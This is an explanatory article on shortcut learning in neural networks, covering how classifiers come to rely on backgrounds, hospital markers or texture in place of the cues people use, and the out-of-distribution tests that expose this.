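# How neural networks' decision rules diverge from the cues people use, and how the divergence is detected

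## Decision rules, cues and what it means for them to diverge

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph, a sound recording or a piece of text, into an output through successive layers of arithmetic. Training adjusts the numbers that govern this arithmetic, called weights, on a large set of examples until the outputs match the known answers. Many networks are classifiers, which assign each input to one of a fixed list of categories, or classes, such as "cat" and "dog". The mapping from inputs to outputs that a trained network implements is its decision rule. Because this rule comes from training and nobody writes it down, even the network's designers have to find out by experiment what it is.

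A decision can depend on any property of the input, such as the outline of an animal, the grass behind it or the brightness of a single pixel. Each such property is a cue, and the network's own computation of it is usually called a feature. Some cues are human-meaningful, which means that people can perceive them and would accept them as evidence for the answer. Designers normally have in mind a rule built on such cues, called the intended rule, such as recognising an animal by its body. A network can be highly accurate while using a different rule, and the usual measure of success, accuracy on examples held back from training, often doesn't reveal this.

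### From an input to a confidence

For a classifier, an image is a list of numbers that record the brightness or colour of each pixel. The layers transform this list step by step, and the last layer produces one score for each class. A function called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities. It raises the constant e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of them all:

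p(class j) = exp(score j) / [exp(score 1) + exp(score 2) + … ]

The textbook chapter *Softmax Regression*, from Dive into Deep Learning, gives an example in which an image receives scores of 1.0 for cat, 2.2 for chicken and 0.3 for dog. The softmax function takes the exponential of each score (2.72, 9.03 and 1.35) and divides it by their sum, giving probabilities of 21%, 69% and 10%. The classifier's output is "chicken", and its confidence, the probability it assigns to that output, is 69%. Language models also use softmax to pick the next word or word fragment from a vocabulary of tens of thousands.

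Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so scores of −10, −5 and −10 give the middle class the same confidence, about 99%, as scores of 0, 5 and 0. High confidence therefore means that one class scored well above the other listed classes, not that the input resembles a typical member of that class. The probabilities must add up to one even if the input belongs to none of the classes.

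A classifier's confidence can differ from its accuracy, so predictions made with 99% confidence may not be right 99 times in 100. Multiplying every score by the same number above one raises the confidence without changing any decision, and training can keep scaling up the scores in this way long after the decisions on the training examples are correct. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that networks had become more accurate over the preceding decade, but their confidence no longer matched their accuracy.

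### How training selects a rule

Training needs a measure of error. For classifiers this is usually the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct class. The loss is 0.37 if the image above shows a chicken and 2.30 if it shows a dog. Training then shifts the weights slightly so that the correct class scores higher and the others lower, and repeats this many times over the whole set of examples.

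The loss on an example depends only on the probability the network assigns to the correct class. If the grass behind a cow raises the score for "cow" as reliably as the cow's outline does, the loss is equally low whichever the network uses.

The standard check after training is an i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) test, which uses data from the same distribution as the training data. Designers usually split their data at random, train on one part and test on the rest. The test detects a network that has only memorised its examples, but it cannot distinguish between two rules that give the same answers throughout that distribution, because a regularity that holds across the training images also holds across the test images.

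*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) groups decision rules into nested sets. The largest set contains every possible rule, most of them useless. Within it are the rules that get the training examples right, some only by overfitting to accidents of those examples. A smaller set also passes the i.i.d. test, which uses new data from the same distribution as the training data. This set contains the intended rule, but also shortcuts, which rely on an incidental correlation and fail when it is removed. Distinguishing shortcuts from the intended rule requires an out-of-distribution (o.o.d.) test, which uses data that differ systematically from the training data.

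Their demonstration uses pictures of stars and moons on a canvas of 200 by 200 pixels. Half of the 4,000 training images show a star, always in the top right or bottom left quarter, and half show a moon, always in the top left or bottom right. A rule that answers "star" wherever there is a white pixel fails, since both shapes contain white pixels. At least three rules fit the training images: one uses shape, one counts white pixels (the moons are smaller), and one uses location. All three give the same answer on any new image made in the same way, so a larger i.i.d. test would not show which one a network had learned.

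People would normally sort these pictures by shape, but a plain three-layer network, in which every unit connects to every unit of the next layer, learned to sort them by location. It got all the training images right. When the researchers scattered the shapes over the whole canvas in 2,000 new images, its accuracy fell to 51.0%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. Shape and size were as informative in the new images as in the old ones, so the network would have stayed well above chance if it had relied on either to any useful degree.

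The researchers also trained a convolutional network on the same images. It applied the same small filters at every position and then averaged the results over the whole image, which discards most of the information about where a shape was. The network scored 100% on both sets. This shows that it didn't depend on location, but doesn't quite show that it used shape, because the moons in the new images were still smaller than the stars and a rule that counted white pixels would also have scored 100%. An o.o.d. test can only distinguish between cues whose correlation it breaks, so excluding that rule would take a further test with randomised sizes.

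Animals also take shortcuts, a pattern comparative psychologists call unintended cue learning. Geirhos and colleagues retell the case of rats that found their way through a maze by smelling the paint on its walls. The rats had appeared to be using subtle differences in the walls' colour, which was surprising because rats have crude colour vision at best, but they lost the ability once the experimenters controlled for odour. The story rests on a personal communication and is best taken as an illustration.

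Experimenters can infer people's rules from their answers in much the same way. *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (2026) compares each participant's responses in a sorting task with nine fixed rules (go by the relevant feature, go by an irrelevant one, always say "good", and so on) and with random guessing, then picks the best fit, allowing for slips. It applies the same procedure to answers sampled from networks, so people and networks can be compared directly. However, the procedure can't identify a rule that isn't among the nine.

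### Why one rule and not another

If several rules fit the data equally well, something other than the data must determine which one a network learns. In the stars-and-moons case it was the architecture. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a cue's predictivity, or how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, or how easily a network can extract it from the input. They built artificial data with two cues, one of which indicated the right class 90% of the time, and amplified the less reliable one. When the less reliable cue was right 85% of the time and amplified 64-fold relative to the other, networks relied on it more than a statistically optimal classifier would, and deeper networks did so more. Linear models showed little of this bias, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it.

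Training can therefore settle on a less accurate rule because its cue is easier to extract. This also happened with ResNet-18, a standard image network, on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours carried the two cues. The network favoured the larger object's colour even when that colour was the less reliable cue. Hermann and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain why networks rely on backgrounds, which usually fill more of a photograph than the object does.

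*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) defines an easy rule, or shortcut, more formally as a rule that agrees with the intended one on every training input and has a shorter description. Suppose the task is to recognise balanced strings, in which every opening bracket has a closing partner, and the training set contains only two positive examples. A rule that accepts only those two strings may have a shorter description than a general rule for balance, but it rejects every longer balanced string. This is one of several definitions, and *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that researchers have still not agreed on a single formal one.

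Chance also affects which rule a network learns. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the arbitrary choices made during training. On the ordinary test images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation 2.4 points, and a copy's accuracy on ordinary images did not predict its accuracy on pixelated ones. Two copies gave different answers on 16% of the ordinary images and on 51% of the images in ObjectNet, a test set that shows familiar objects in unusual settings and positions. The low average on pixelated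 images shows that most of the weakness was common to all the copies, but they had not all learned the same rule, and their scores on ordinary images did not reveal this.

However, *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared i.i.d. and o.o.d. accuracy across more than 3,000 trained models and found that the two often rise together closely. For 219 ImageNet models tested on a newly collected set of similar photographs, a straight line accounted for 99.6% of the variation after the accuracies were rescaled. Such evidence suggests that a better i.i.d. score is a good reason to expect better results elsewhere. The pattern did not hold for slides of breast tissue, where models with 95% accuracy on the hospitals they were trained on ranged from about 50% to 95% at a new one.

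Later work suggests that the regularity is partly a product of averaging. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched the o.o.d. sets of common benchmarks for groups of examples on which models with higher i.i.d. accuracy did worse. Some of the groups they found made up more than half of the set. A search like this will find some reversals by chance, but the groups were semantically coherent, which makes chance a less likely explanation. For example, Jarvis (2026) reports in *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* that models that were better at diagnosing chest X-rays overall did worse on patients with an enlarged central chest cavity or conditions of the membrane around the lungs. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*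 adds that many o.o.d. benchmarks leave the misleading correlation in place, so relying on it doesn't lower a network's accuracy. The same was true of the stars-and-moons images, where a rule based on size would have passed because the moons were still smaller than the stars in the new images.

### Four kinds of divergence

Accuracy is an imprecise measure of what a rule responds to. Comparing people's and a network's responses to the same inputs is more direct, and it reveals four kinds of mismatch.

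Sometimes a network relies on a cue that people can name but would not use. Geirhos and colleagues cite networks that misclassify a cow on a beach, and one that labelled a green hillside with no animals on it as a herd of grazing sheep. People can see the grass too, but they don't count it as evidence of a sheep.

Networks sometimes classify images with high confidence when people see nothing recognizable in them. Standard image networks classify certain abstract patterns as "guitar" with high confidence, and they can classify a real photograph just as confidently when nearly all of its pixels are missing.

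A network may also change its answer when people see no change. Altering the pixels too slightly for people to notice, or shifting the whole picture by a few pixels, can turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

In the reverse case, a network keeps its answer when people see something different. Geirhos and colleagues show pairs of images that networks put in the same class although people see almost nothing in common between them. Researchers can also synthesise images that look like noise to people but produce nearly the same internal activity in a network as a natural photograph does.

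A single rule can produce all of these kinds of observation. In the stars-and-moons task, for example, a network could classify purely by location, a cue that people can name but would not use. It would label a faint smudge in the top right quarter a star. A star near the midline would be labelled a moon after moving a few pixels, and a moon put exactly where a star had been would be labelled a star. But each observation needs its own kind of test, so someone who runs only one test can miss a divergence that another would expose. A network with this rule generalises widely, but in a direction its designers did not intend.

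### Different from people, and wrong

None of the four comparisons shows that the network is mistaken. They all use human responses as the reference, which is reasonable for naming everyday objects, since "cat" means what people use it to mean. In other tasks the correct answer does not depend on human judgement, and people may miss evidence that the network uses. Geirhos and colleagues make the same point about medicine, where the aim may be to improve on human performance, which a network confined to the human rule could not do.

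Radiologists grade the severity of knee arthritis from X-rays, but some groups of patients report more pain than others at the same grade. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research* describes a network that Pierson and colleagues trained on the X-rays of 2,877 people to predict the pain those patients reported. Its predictions accounted for more of the difference in pain between groups than the radiologists' grades did, which suggests that the images contain evidence of painful damage that the grades leave out. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* presents the network as an example of an algorithm built to remedy a disparity in care. If its designers had trained it to reproduce the grades, it would have agreed more with the radiologists but given doctors less information about their patients' pain.

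For some questions, expert agreement barely works as a standard. In *A deep learning method for predicting knee osteoarthritis radiographic progression from MRI*, two radiologists tried to predict which knees would get worse within twelve months. They scored 57.8% and 59.7% on a measure where guessing gives 50%, and described most of their choices as virtually random.

In chess, people have learned unfamiliar cues from a neural network. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) reports that AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength by playing against itself, uses patterns that do not occur in human games. After four leading grandmasters studied positions that illustrated these patterns, all four did better on such positions. The sample is small, but the result is evidence that a cue can be useful even when it is foreign to people.

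A rule can also rest on an incidental cue and cause no errors as long as the cue stays correlated with the label. *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* (2026) shows this in a small mathematical model, where a correlation in the training data, a learned tendency to use it and failure on new data are separate events. With training held fixed, the same learned tendency did no harm on test data where the shortcut's correlation with the label was 0.70, but led to failure where it was −0.30.

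Whether a network uses the same cues as people is a separate question from whether its cues will remain reliable where it is deployed. Answering the second question requires a check that does not come from human classification, such as the patient's report, the later scan or the result of the game. A cue that people overlook can pass or fail that check. Geirhos and colleagues mention a network that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays partly by recognising the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and combining that with how common the disease was there. It did well on scans from the hospitals it had been trained on, but not on scans from other hospitals.

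## Shortcut features and tests that break the correlation

Most photographs of cows also show grass. A network trained on them can learn to rely on the grass, and an i.i.d. test won't expose this. Researchers usually detect it by building a test set in which the correlation no longer holds and measuring how far accuracy falls.

### Cows, camels and the ground they stand on

Suppose a collection holds 500 photographs of cows and 500 of camels. The cows stand on grass in 475 photographs and on sand in 25, and the camels stand on sand in 475 and on grass in 25. A rule that uses only the ground, answering "cow" for grass and "camel" for sand, scores 95% on an i.i.d. test. If the testers pair animals with ground at random, the rule scores 50%. If they swap grass and sand in every photograph, the rule is right only for the 50 animals that originally stood on the unusual ground, and it scores 5%.

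Each combination of animal and ground is a group, and worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy on any one group. The ground rule has a worst-group accuracy of 0% because it misclassifies every cow on sand and every camel on grass. Worst-group accuracy can be measured on the existing photographs once the ground in each is labeled, although a figure based on 25 photographs is imprecise.

Real networks usually mix cues, so their scores are less extreme. If q is the share of photographs with the usual ground, overall accuracy is

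accuracy = q × (accuracy on usual ground) + (1 − q) × (accuracy on unusual ground)

The table compares three rules. The first identifies the animal from the ground alone. The second ignores the ground and recognises the animal 90% of the time. The third uses both the ground and the animal, and is right on 98% of photographs with the usual ground and 60% of the others.

| Test | Ground only | Animal only | Mixed |
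|---|---|---|---|
| i.i.d. | 95% | 90% | 96% |
| Ground randomised | 50% | 90% | 79% |
| Ground swapped | 5% | 90% | 62% |
| Worst group | 0% | 90% | 60% |

The animal rule scores lowest of the three on the i.i.d. test. Anyone choosing by that score would pick the mixed rule, which fails on two in five animals in unusual places.

### Animals in unfamiliar places

In *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), Beery, Van Horn and Perona gave a commercial recognition service three photographs of cows. The service labelled the one in an alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99, but "cow" was not among its top five labels for either of the two taken by the sea. Three photographs are too few to support a general conclusion, so the researchers built a larger test from camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by heat or movement. No photographer chooses the scene, and the background at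 each camera hardly changes.

"Recognition in Terra Incognita" used 57,868 images from 20 locations in the American Southwest, with 15 classes of animal. It trained Inception-v3, an image network pretrained on ImageNet, on images from ten of the locations, then tested it on images taken there on different days and on images from nine new locations. Excluding empty frames, the network misclassified 19.1% of the images from familiar locations and 41.0% of those from new ones. The overall mix of species was similar in the two test sets, so differences in species probably don't explain the gap. But each location had its own mix, so the background was a clue to which animal was in the image.

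Another of their experiments suggests that scenery does not explain the whole gap. When they trained and tested on images cropped to a box around the animal, the error rate fell to 8.1% at familiar locations and 19.6% at new ones. The gap shrank from 22 percentage points to 11, but the error rate still more than doubled at new locations. Some ground remains visible inside the box, and lighting, camera type and the animal's angle to the camera also vary between sites. Because moving to a new site breaks many correlations at once, the test shows that a network depends on something local but does not identify it.

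More training photographs from the same places helped little. Accuracy on cropped images of animals at new sites was 80.6% with a quarter of the training images, 83.0% with half and 83.4% with all of them. Geirhos and colleagues point out that, in general, enlarging a dataset doesn't remove its shortcuts, since the larger set usually has the same systematic biases. Generalising between sites was still a research problem in 2026, when *WildIng* presented a model designed to withstand geographical change and tested it on these images and others from the Serengeti.

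### Exchanging the background

To measure how much the background contributes, an experimenter has to change it without changing the object. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) did this with ImageNet photographs sorted into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and vehicle. They cut out the objects and pasted them onto backgrounds from other photographs. In one version, the new background came from the same class, so a dog still appeared in a typical dog setting. In the other, it came from a class picked at random. Both versions have the same rough edges and other traces of editing, so the difference in a model's accuracy between them measures the effect of the background's class.

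Accuracy was 6 to 14 percentage points lower on random backgrounds than on same-class backgrounds for networks trained on the whole of ImageNet, and 13 to 22 points lower for networks trained on the nine classes alone. One network scored 96.2% on the original photographs, 82.3% on same-class backgrounds and 76.3% on random ones. About 14 points of that 20-point drop appeared even though the background still suited the object. Testing without the same-class control would have made the whole drop look like reliance on background.

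The researchers also trained networks on photographs in which they had replaced the object with strips of background. These networks classified around 40% to 50% of images correctly, compared with 11% for random guessing. Part of this accuracy may come from the size of the replaced area, which reveals the size of the object. A network trained only on objects against black backgrounds still classified about 23% of the images without objects correctly.

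For 87.5% of objects, they found at least one background that made a network answer with the background's class. This is a worst-case figure, obtained by searching through many backgrounds for each object, so it is a poor estimate of how often an ordinary change of scene causes an error. Some backgrounds, however, worked on many objects. One taken from an insect photograph led a network to answer "insect" for 52% of the objects that were not insects.

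Training on random backgrounds removed most of the dependence. It raised accuracy on objects with random backgrounds by 17.3 points but somewhat lowered accuracy on the original photographs, where the background is useful evidence. Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy were better at classifying from the background alone. They also lost less accuracy when the background changed, so progress on ImageNet didn't come only from better use of backgrounds.

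People use scenery too. Geirhos and colleagues note that people react faster to an object in its expected surroundings, but that missing surroundings worsen their answers much less than a network's. Xiao and colleagues did not test people on their edited images, so their results don't measure this difference.

Newer models still have this problem. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) reports that object recognition declines monotonically as semantic distance, or how unrelated an object is to its surroundings, increases. As a control, the researchers put the same objects on plain black, plain white or random noise with a natural-looking mix of coarse and fine detail. These backgrounds contain no scene, so they test whether a model can recognise the object alone. If it can, its failure in an odd setting is due to the setting rather than a poor view of the object.

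### Hospitals as backgrounds

The hospital where a chest X-ray was taken can be a shortcut feature. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Labels derived from the radiologists' reports marked pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai scans, but in only 1.2% of those from NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana.

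The performance measure was AUC, the probability that a network gives a randomly chosen scan with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen scan without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. On the pooled scans from Mount Sinai and NIH, a rule that ignored the image and ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient reached 0.861, because more than 90% of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, while about 80% of the scans without pneumonia came from NIH.

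A network trained on both hospitals' scans scored 0.931 on new scans from the same pool and 0.815 on scans from Indiana. Within a single hospital, where knowing the hospital doesn't help rank patients, it scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. The pooled score therefore overstated how well the network could tell sick patients from healthy ones at the same hospital.

The researchers trained a separate network to identify the hospital, although this result is often attributed to the pneumonia network. The separate network recognised 99.95% of NIH scans and 99.98% of Mount Sinai scans, which proves that the images contain this information but not that the pneumonia network used it. Their experiment that changed only the correlation between hospital and pneumonia gives better evidence. They assembled training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with pneumonia in 5% of patients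 overall. When both hospitals had a rate of 5%, the network's AUC was 0.739 on the pooled test and 0.732 in Indiana. When Mount Sinai had a rate of 9.9% and NIH 0.1%, the pooled score rose to 0.899 and the Indiana score fell to 0.641. That Indiana score is uncertain because the scans included only 39 cases of pneumonia (the 95% interval runs from 0.552 to 0.730), but the two scores moved in opposite directions, as they would if the network relied on the hospital.

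Training and testing within one hospital might not solve the problem. A network also correctly identified whether each portable test scan from Mount Sinai came from the inpatient wards or the emergency department, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%).

The COVID-19 pandemic produced a more extreme case. Several teams had built detectors from scans of infected patients in one collection and scans of uninfected patients in another, so any systematic difference between the collections matched the diagnosis perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, call this near worst-case confounding. It is as if every cow in the earlier example stood on grass and every camel on sand. The mismatched groups are empty, so worst-group accuracy can't be calculated from the available data.

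To reproduce the approach, the researchers combined 408 scans of COVID-19 patients, many of them cut from figures in scientific papers, with 112,120 scans from the NIH. Networks trained on this mixture did very well on held-out scans from the same collections but lost half their predictive performance on scans from Spain. Simpler models showed the same gap. The gap also persisted when the researchers counted a Spanish scan as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of the disease, so mismatched labelling is unlikely to explain it.

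Radiographers mark the left or right side of the body with a small letter or token, and the style of the marker differed between the collections. The researchers then swapped the markers between two scans, one from an infected patient and one from an uninfected patient. The network's estimated odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the uninfected patient and fell by a factor of about 280 for the infected one. Almost none of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size had as large an effect. This is strong evidence that the network used the marker in those two scans, though a single pair doesn't show how much it relied on markers overall.

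The detectors did not necessarily endanger patients. DeGrave, in an account published by the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), judges that such models were rarely or never used clinically, partly because doctors usually diagnose COVID-19 with a laboratory test. The greater harm may have been wasted effort. According to *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, a systematic review one year into the pandemic found a lack of clinically viable models for reading scans, and shortcut learning was a major reason.

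### Why training favours easily extracted cues

In most of these experiments, the images also contained the intended evidence, but the shortcut may have been easier to extract. To separate how easily a cue can be extracted (its availability) from how reliably it indicates the right answer (its predictivity), Hermann and colleagues used Waterbirds, a set of composite images of birds against land or water. They trained ResNet-18 networks to classify the bird, whose appearance indicated the right answer 99% of the time, and varied how often the background did.

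As the background became more predictive, accuracy on pictures where bird and background conflicted fell much more steeply than it would for a statistically optimal classifier. Accuracy on those pictures recovered when the researchers made the background smaller, removed patches of it or took away its colour. These changes made the background harder to use but no less predictive, so the networks must have relied on it partly because of its availability.

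They also derived the trade-off mathematically for a very wide network with two layers. Each input is the sum of two cues, where cue i has an amplification aᵢ and its average value in each class lies a distance μᵢ from the boundary between the classes. A larger μ means a more predictive cue. A linear network shows no bias towards the amplified cue. A network of ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input, is more sensitive to whichever cue has the larger product:

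a₁μ₁ compared with a₂μ₂

A cue that is right 90% of the time has a μ of 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has a μ of 1.04. By this formula, the less reliable cue has more influence once its amplification exceeds about 1.24 times the other's. The derivation assumes that examples vary little around their class average and uses a quadratic approximation of the ReLU network, so it is better evidence for the direction of the bias than for its size.

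In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) track a network during training. Their inputs are lists of d values, each +1 or −1. The correct label is +1 if the first two values differ and −1 if they are the same (the exclusive or, or XOR, function). Neither of these values predicts the label alone, so the network has to combine them. The third value is the shortcut, which equals the label in all but a fraction λ of the examples. The remaining values are random.

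The network trains by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the weights after each batch of examples. At first the weights for the shortcut and for XOR both grow in proportion to their size, but the shortcut also gets an initial push larger than XOR's by a factor of about the square root of d, because a single unit can read the shortcut directly. Soon the network classifies the typical examples correctly by the shortcut alone. The loss on those examples then shrinks towards zero, so the network learns little else from them.

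The theorem states that, as d grows, accuracy approaches 100% on the examples where the shortcut agrees with the label and 0% on the exceptions. This holds even after about as many examples as the same kind of network would need to learn XOR if there were no shortcut. The proof assumes:

- a two-layer ReLU network with both layers trained on the logistic loss, the two-class form of cross-entropy;
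- labels without errors, and fresh random examples at every step;
- small initial weights, a small learning rate and large batches, with limits on the number of units that depend on d;
- a fraction of exceptions, λ, that shrinks towards zero faster than 1/log d.

The last condition is the most restrictive. It is needed to prove that the shortcut still dominates at the end, but not that it grows first. In simulations with 100 values per input and a larger, fixed share of exceptions, some units began to pick up XOR after about 500 steps, and the network eventually classified both groups correctly. The shortcut still survived in a separate set of units.

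LaBonte and Muthukumar also analyse a simplified version with a single unit. Once the shortcut has settled, XOR grows at a rate of 2λ(1 − λ) × ln[(1 − λ)/λ]. This rate is 0.28 if 5% of the examples are exceptions and 0.09 if 1% are, so learning the intended rule takes roughly three times as long with 1%. Photographs are far more complicated than lists of signs, but the calculation suggests why a few photographs of cows on sand may help training more than many more of cows on grass.

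### Correlations that stay intact

A shifted test set exposes a shortcut only if it breaks the correlation that the shortcut relies on, as in the stars and moons example. Someone who edits images to break a correlation has to suspect that correlation first. Data from a new hospital may break correlations that nobody suspected, but not those that also hold at the training hospitals.

Zech and colleagues give the example of pneumothorax, in which air collects between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it with a chest tube, so a tube appears in many scans with the diagnosis. A network that relied on tubes could do well at any hospital with the same practice but miss the untreated patients in an emergency department who most need the diagnosis.

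Some of the performance that the COVID-19 detectors kept on the Spanish scans may also rest on shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks can detect a patient's sex, and the direction in which the X-rays passed through the body, about as well at new hospitals as at the ones they were trained on. If either is related to infection in both places, a detector can use it and still pass the external test.

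Checking the data before training has a similar limit, because a clean result rules out only the shortcuts that were tested. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each test a collection of scans for one named shortcut. They showed that sharpness and contrast predicted the diagnosis in COVIDx, a widely available COVID-19 collection, but detected no such shortcuts in three collections curated by medical professionals. At Mount Sinai, a network had already distinguished scans from different departments before Zech and colleagues looked through the images by hand and discovered that the emergency department's scans were stored with black and white reversed.

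Worst-group accuracy also depends on foresight, because someone has to decide which groups to label. Suppose that every cow in the 1,000 photographs wore an ear tag and no camel did. A rule that used only the tag would score 100% on the i.i.d. test, on the tests with the ground randomised or swapped, and on the worst of the four groups. To find the tag, an investigator would have to start from what the network computes rather than from a list of suspected cues.

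## Shape, texture and colour in image recognition

Researchers can separate a cow from its usual background by photographing it on sand instead of grass, but a photograph in any setting shows both its outline and its hide. To test shape and texture separately, they have to make images that combine one object's shape with another's texture, or weaken one cue and measure how much the network's accuracy falls. These methods have led to opposite conclusions about whether convolutional networks rely mainly on texture, and researchers still disagreed in 2026.

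### An elephant's skin on a cat

Many researchers used to assume that convolutional neural networks (CNNs) combine edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested this assumption with pictures that have the shape of one class and the texture of another. They define texture as a pattern with the same statistics throughout a region, such as fur or a wall of identical bottles, and shape as the set of contours that describe an object's three-dimensional form.

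The pictures were made by style transfer, which uses a trained network to combine two images. A computer adjusts a new picture to meet two targets. The network's features at each position should resemble those of the first image, say a cat, which preserves the layout. The correlations between features, averaged over all positions, should resemble those of the second image, say a close-up of elephant skin. Averaging discards position, so the second image contributes mainly its surface pattern.

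The researchers used 160 images of objects on white backgrounds and 48 images of textures, each set divided evenly among 16 categories such as cat, car and bottle. They kept only source images that all four of their networks classified correctly. They then made five pictures for every pairing of a shape category with a texture category, 1,280 in all, and excluded from the analysis the 80 whose shape and texture came from the same category.

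Ten people saw each picture for a fifth of a second, followed by a noise pattern that limited further visual processing. They then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 category icons. The instructions asked what object they saw and favoured neither cue. The networks classified the same pictures, and the researchers translated their ImageNet classes into the 16 categories. The result is a single number:

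shape bias = n_s / (n_s + n_t)

Here n_s is the number of answers that matched the shape and n_t the number that matched the texture. Answers that matched neither are excluded, and many of the pictures were hard for both people and networks to recognise.

The shape bias was 95.9% for people. Among convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, it was 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. People still showed a substantial shape bias when told to ignore the shape and name the texture. Another control experiment used silhouettes filled with texture instead of style transfer. People again went by shape, but the networks' texture bias was weaker, so the size of that bias depends partly on how the pictures are made.

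Whether a network relies on shape or texture also depends on its training. Repainting every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting mostly preserved the outlines but made the surface pattern nearly useless for telling classes apart. A ResNet-50 trained on these images had a shape bias of 81%. It also coped better than a ResNet-50 trained on the original photographs with almost every distortion tested except blur.

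### Recognition from small patches

A network has little need to learn overall shape to classify ordinary ImageNet photographs. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, showed this with networks called BagNets. A BagNet scores each small patch of an image separately for every class, then averages the scores over all patches and applies softmax. The average does not depend on where the patches were in the image, so the network has no information about how the parts fit together.

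Even so, BagNets using patches of 33 by 33 pixels, about 2% of the area of a standard image, ranked the correct class among their top five for 87.6% of images. With patches of 17 by 17 pixels, this top-5 accuracy was 80.5%, about the same as that of AlexNet, which uses the whole image.

Small patches therefore hold enough evidence to classify most of these photographs, but ordinary networks might still use other cues. Brendel and Bethge tested VGG-16 on images rebuilt as textures, which kept most local patterns but scrambled the layout. Its accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people find many of these images very hard to recognise. Masking two parts of an image also had nearly independent effects on VGG-16 if the parts were more than about 30 pixels apart. Distant parts interacted more in deeper and more accurate networks, so a BagNet is a poorer model of those networks.

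A small patch of an image can contain shape as well as texture. BagNets recognised flamingos by their beaks, and the tench, a large fish, by the fingers of the anglers holding it up. One patch may hold most of a beak's contour. The BagNet results are therefore evidence that networks don't need overall shape to recognise objects, but they don't distinguish texture from local shape.

### Objections to the conflicting pictures

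Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raise three objections to the cue-conflict experiment. Style transfer carries over colour and fragments of contour along with the texture, so a network that answers "chair" for an image with a chair's texture may have recognised pieces of a chair. It also spreads the texture over the background, so the texture covers more of the picture than the shape does. The icons that people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have biased them towards shape. The control experiment with different instructions doesn't rule out this last effect if it used the same icons.

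Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, also find signs of leakage between the cues. The classes whose textures networks recognised best tended to be the ones they recognised best from silhouettes or edges. This suggests that the transferred textures contained some shape, although some classes may simply be easier in any form. Kim and colleagues also asked people to name both cues in the original pictures. People identified 78% of the shapes but only 42% of the textures, so the human preference for shape may partly reflect difficulty recognising the textures.

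The shape-bias formula doesn't measure how often a network recognises either cue. A network that names the shape in 8% of pictures and the texture in 2% has a shape bias of 8/(8 + 2), or 80%. A network that names the shape in 80% and the texture in 20% has the same shape bias, although it recognises each cue ten times as often. The ratio can also rise while shape recognition gets worse, if texture recognition falls by a larger proportion. Kim and colleagues found something similar when they stored networks' numbers at lower and lower precision. Shape bias rose on the original pictures, while sensitivity to both cues, measured separately on new pictures, fell.

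Another of their criticisms supports the original conclusion. The cue-conflict analysis ignores classes outside the permitted categories, so a network whose first choice is "rabbit" and second choice is "cat" gets credit for "cat". With this restriction, convolutional networks on average named the shape in 20% of pictures and the texture in 30%. When all 1,000 ImageNet classes were allowed, they named the shape in 4% and the texture in 21%. By these averages, the shape's share of the correct answers falls from 40% to 16%, so removing the restriction makes the texture preference look stronger.

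Kim and colleagues' replacement, REFINED-BIAS, shows each cue by itself. It uses ten categories that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten that they recognise mainly by texture, such as strawberries. The shape pictures are white contours on black, and the texture pictures are rearranged patches from inside the object. People identified 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures.

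A network's sensitivity to a cue is the average of 1/r, where r is the correct class's rank when the network's scores are sorted from highest to lowest. For ResNet-50, texture accounted for 0.49 of the combined shape and texture sensitivity, compared with a texture preference of 0.77 on the original pictures.

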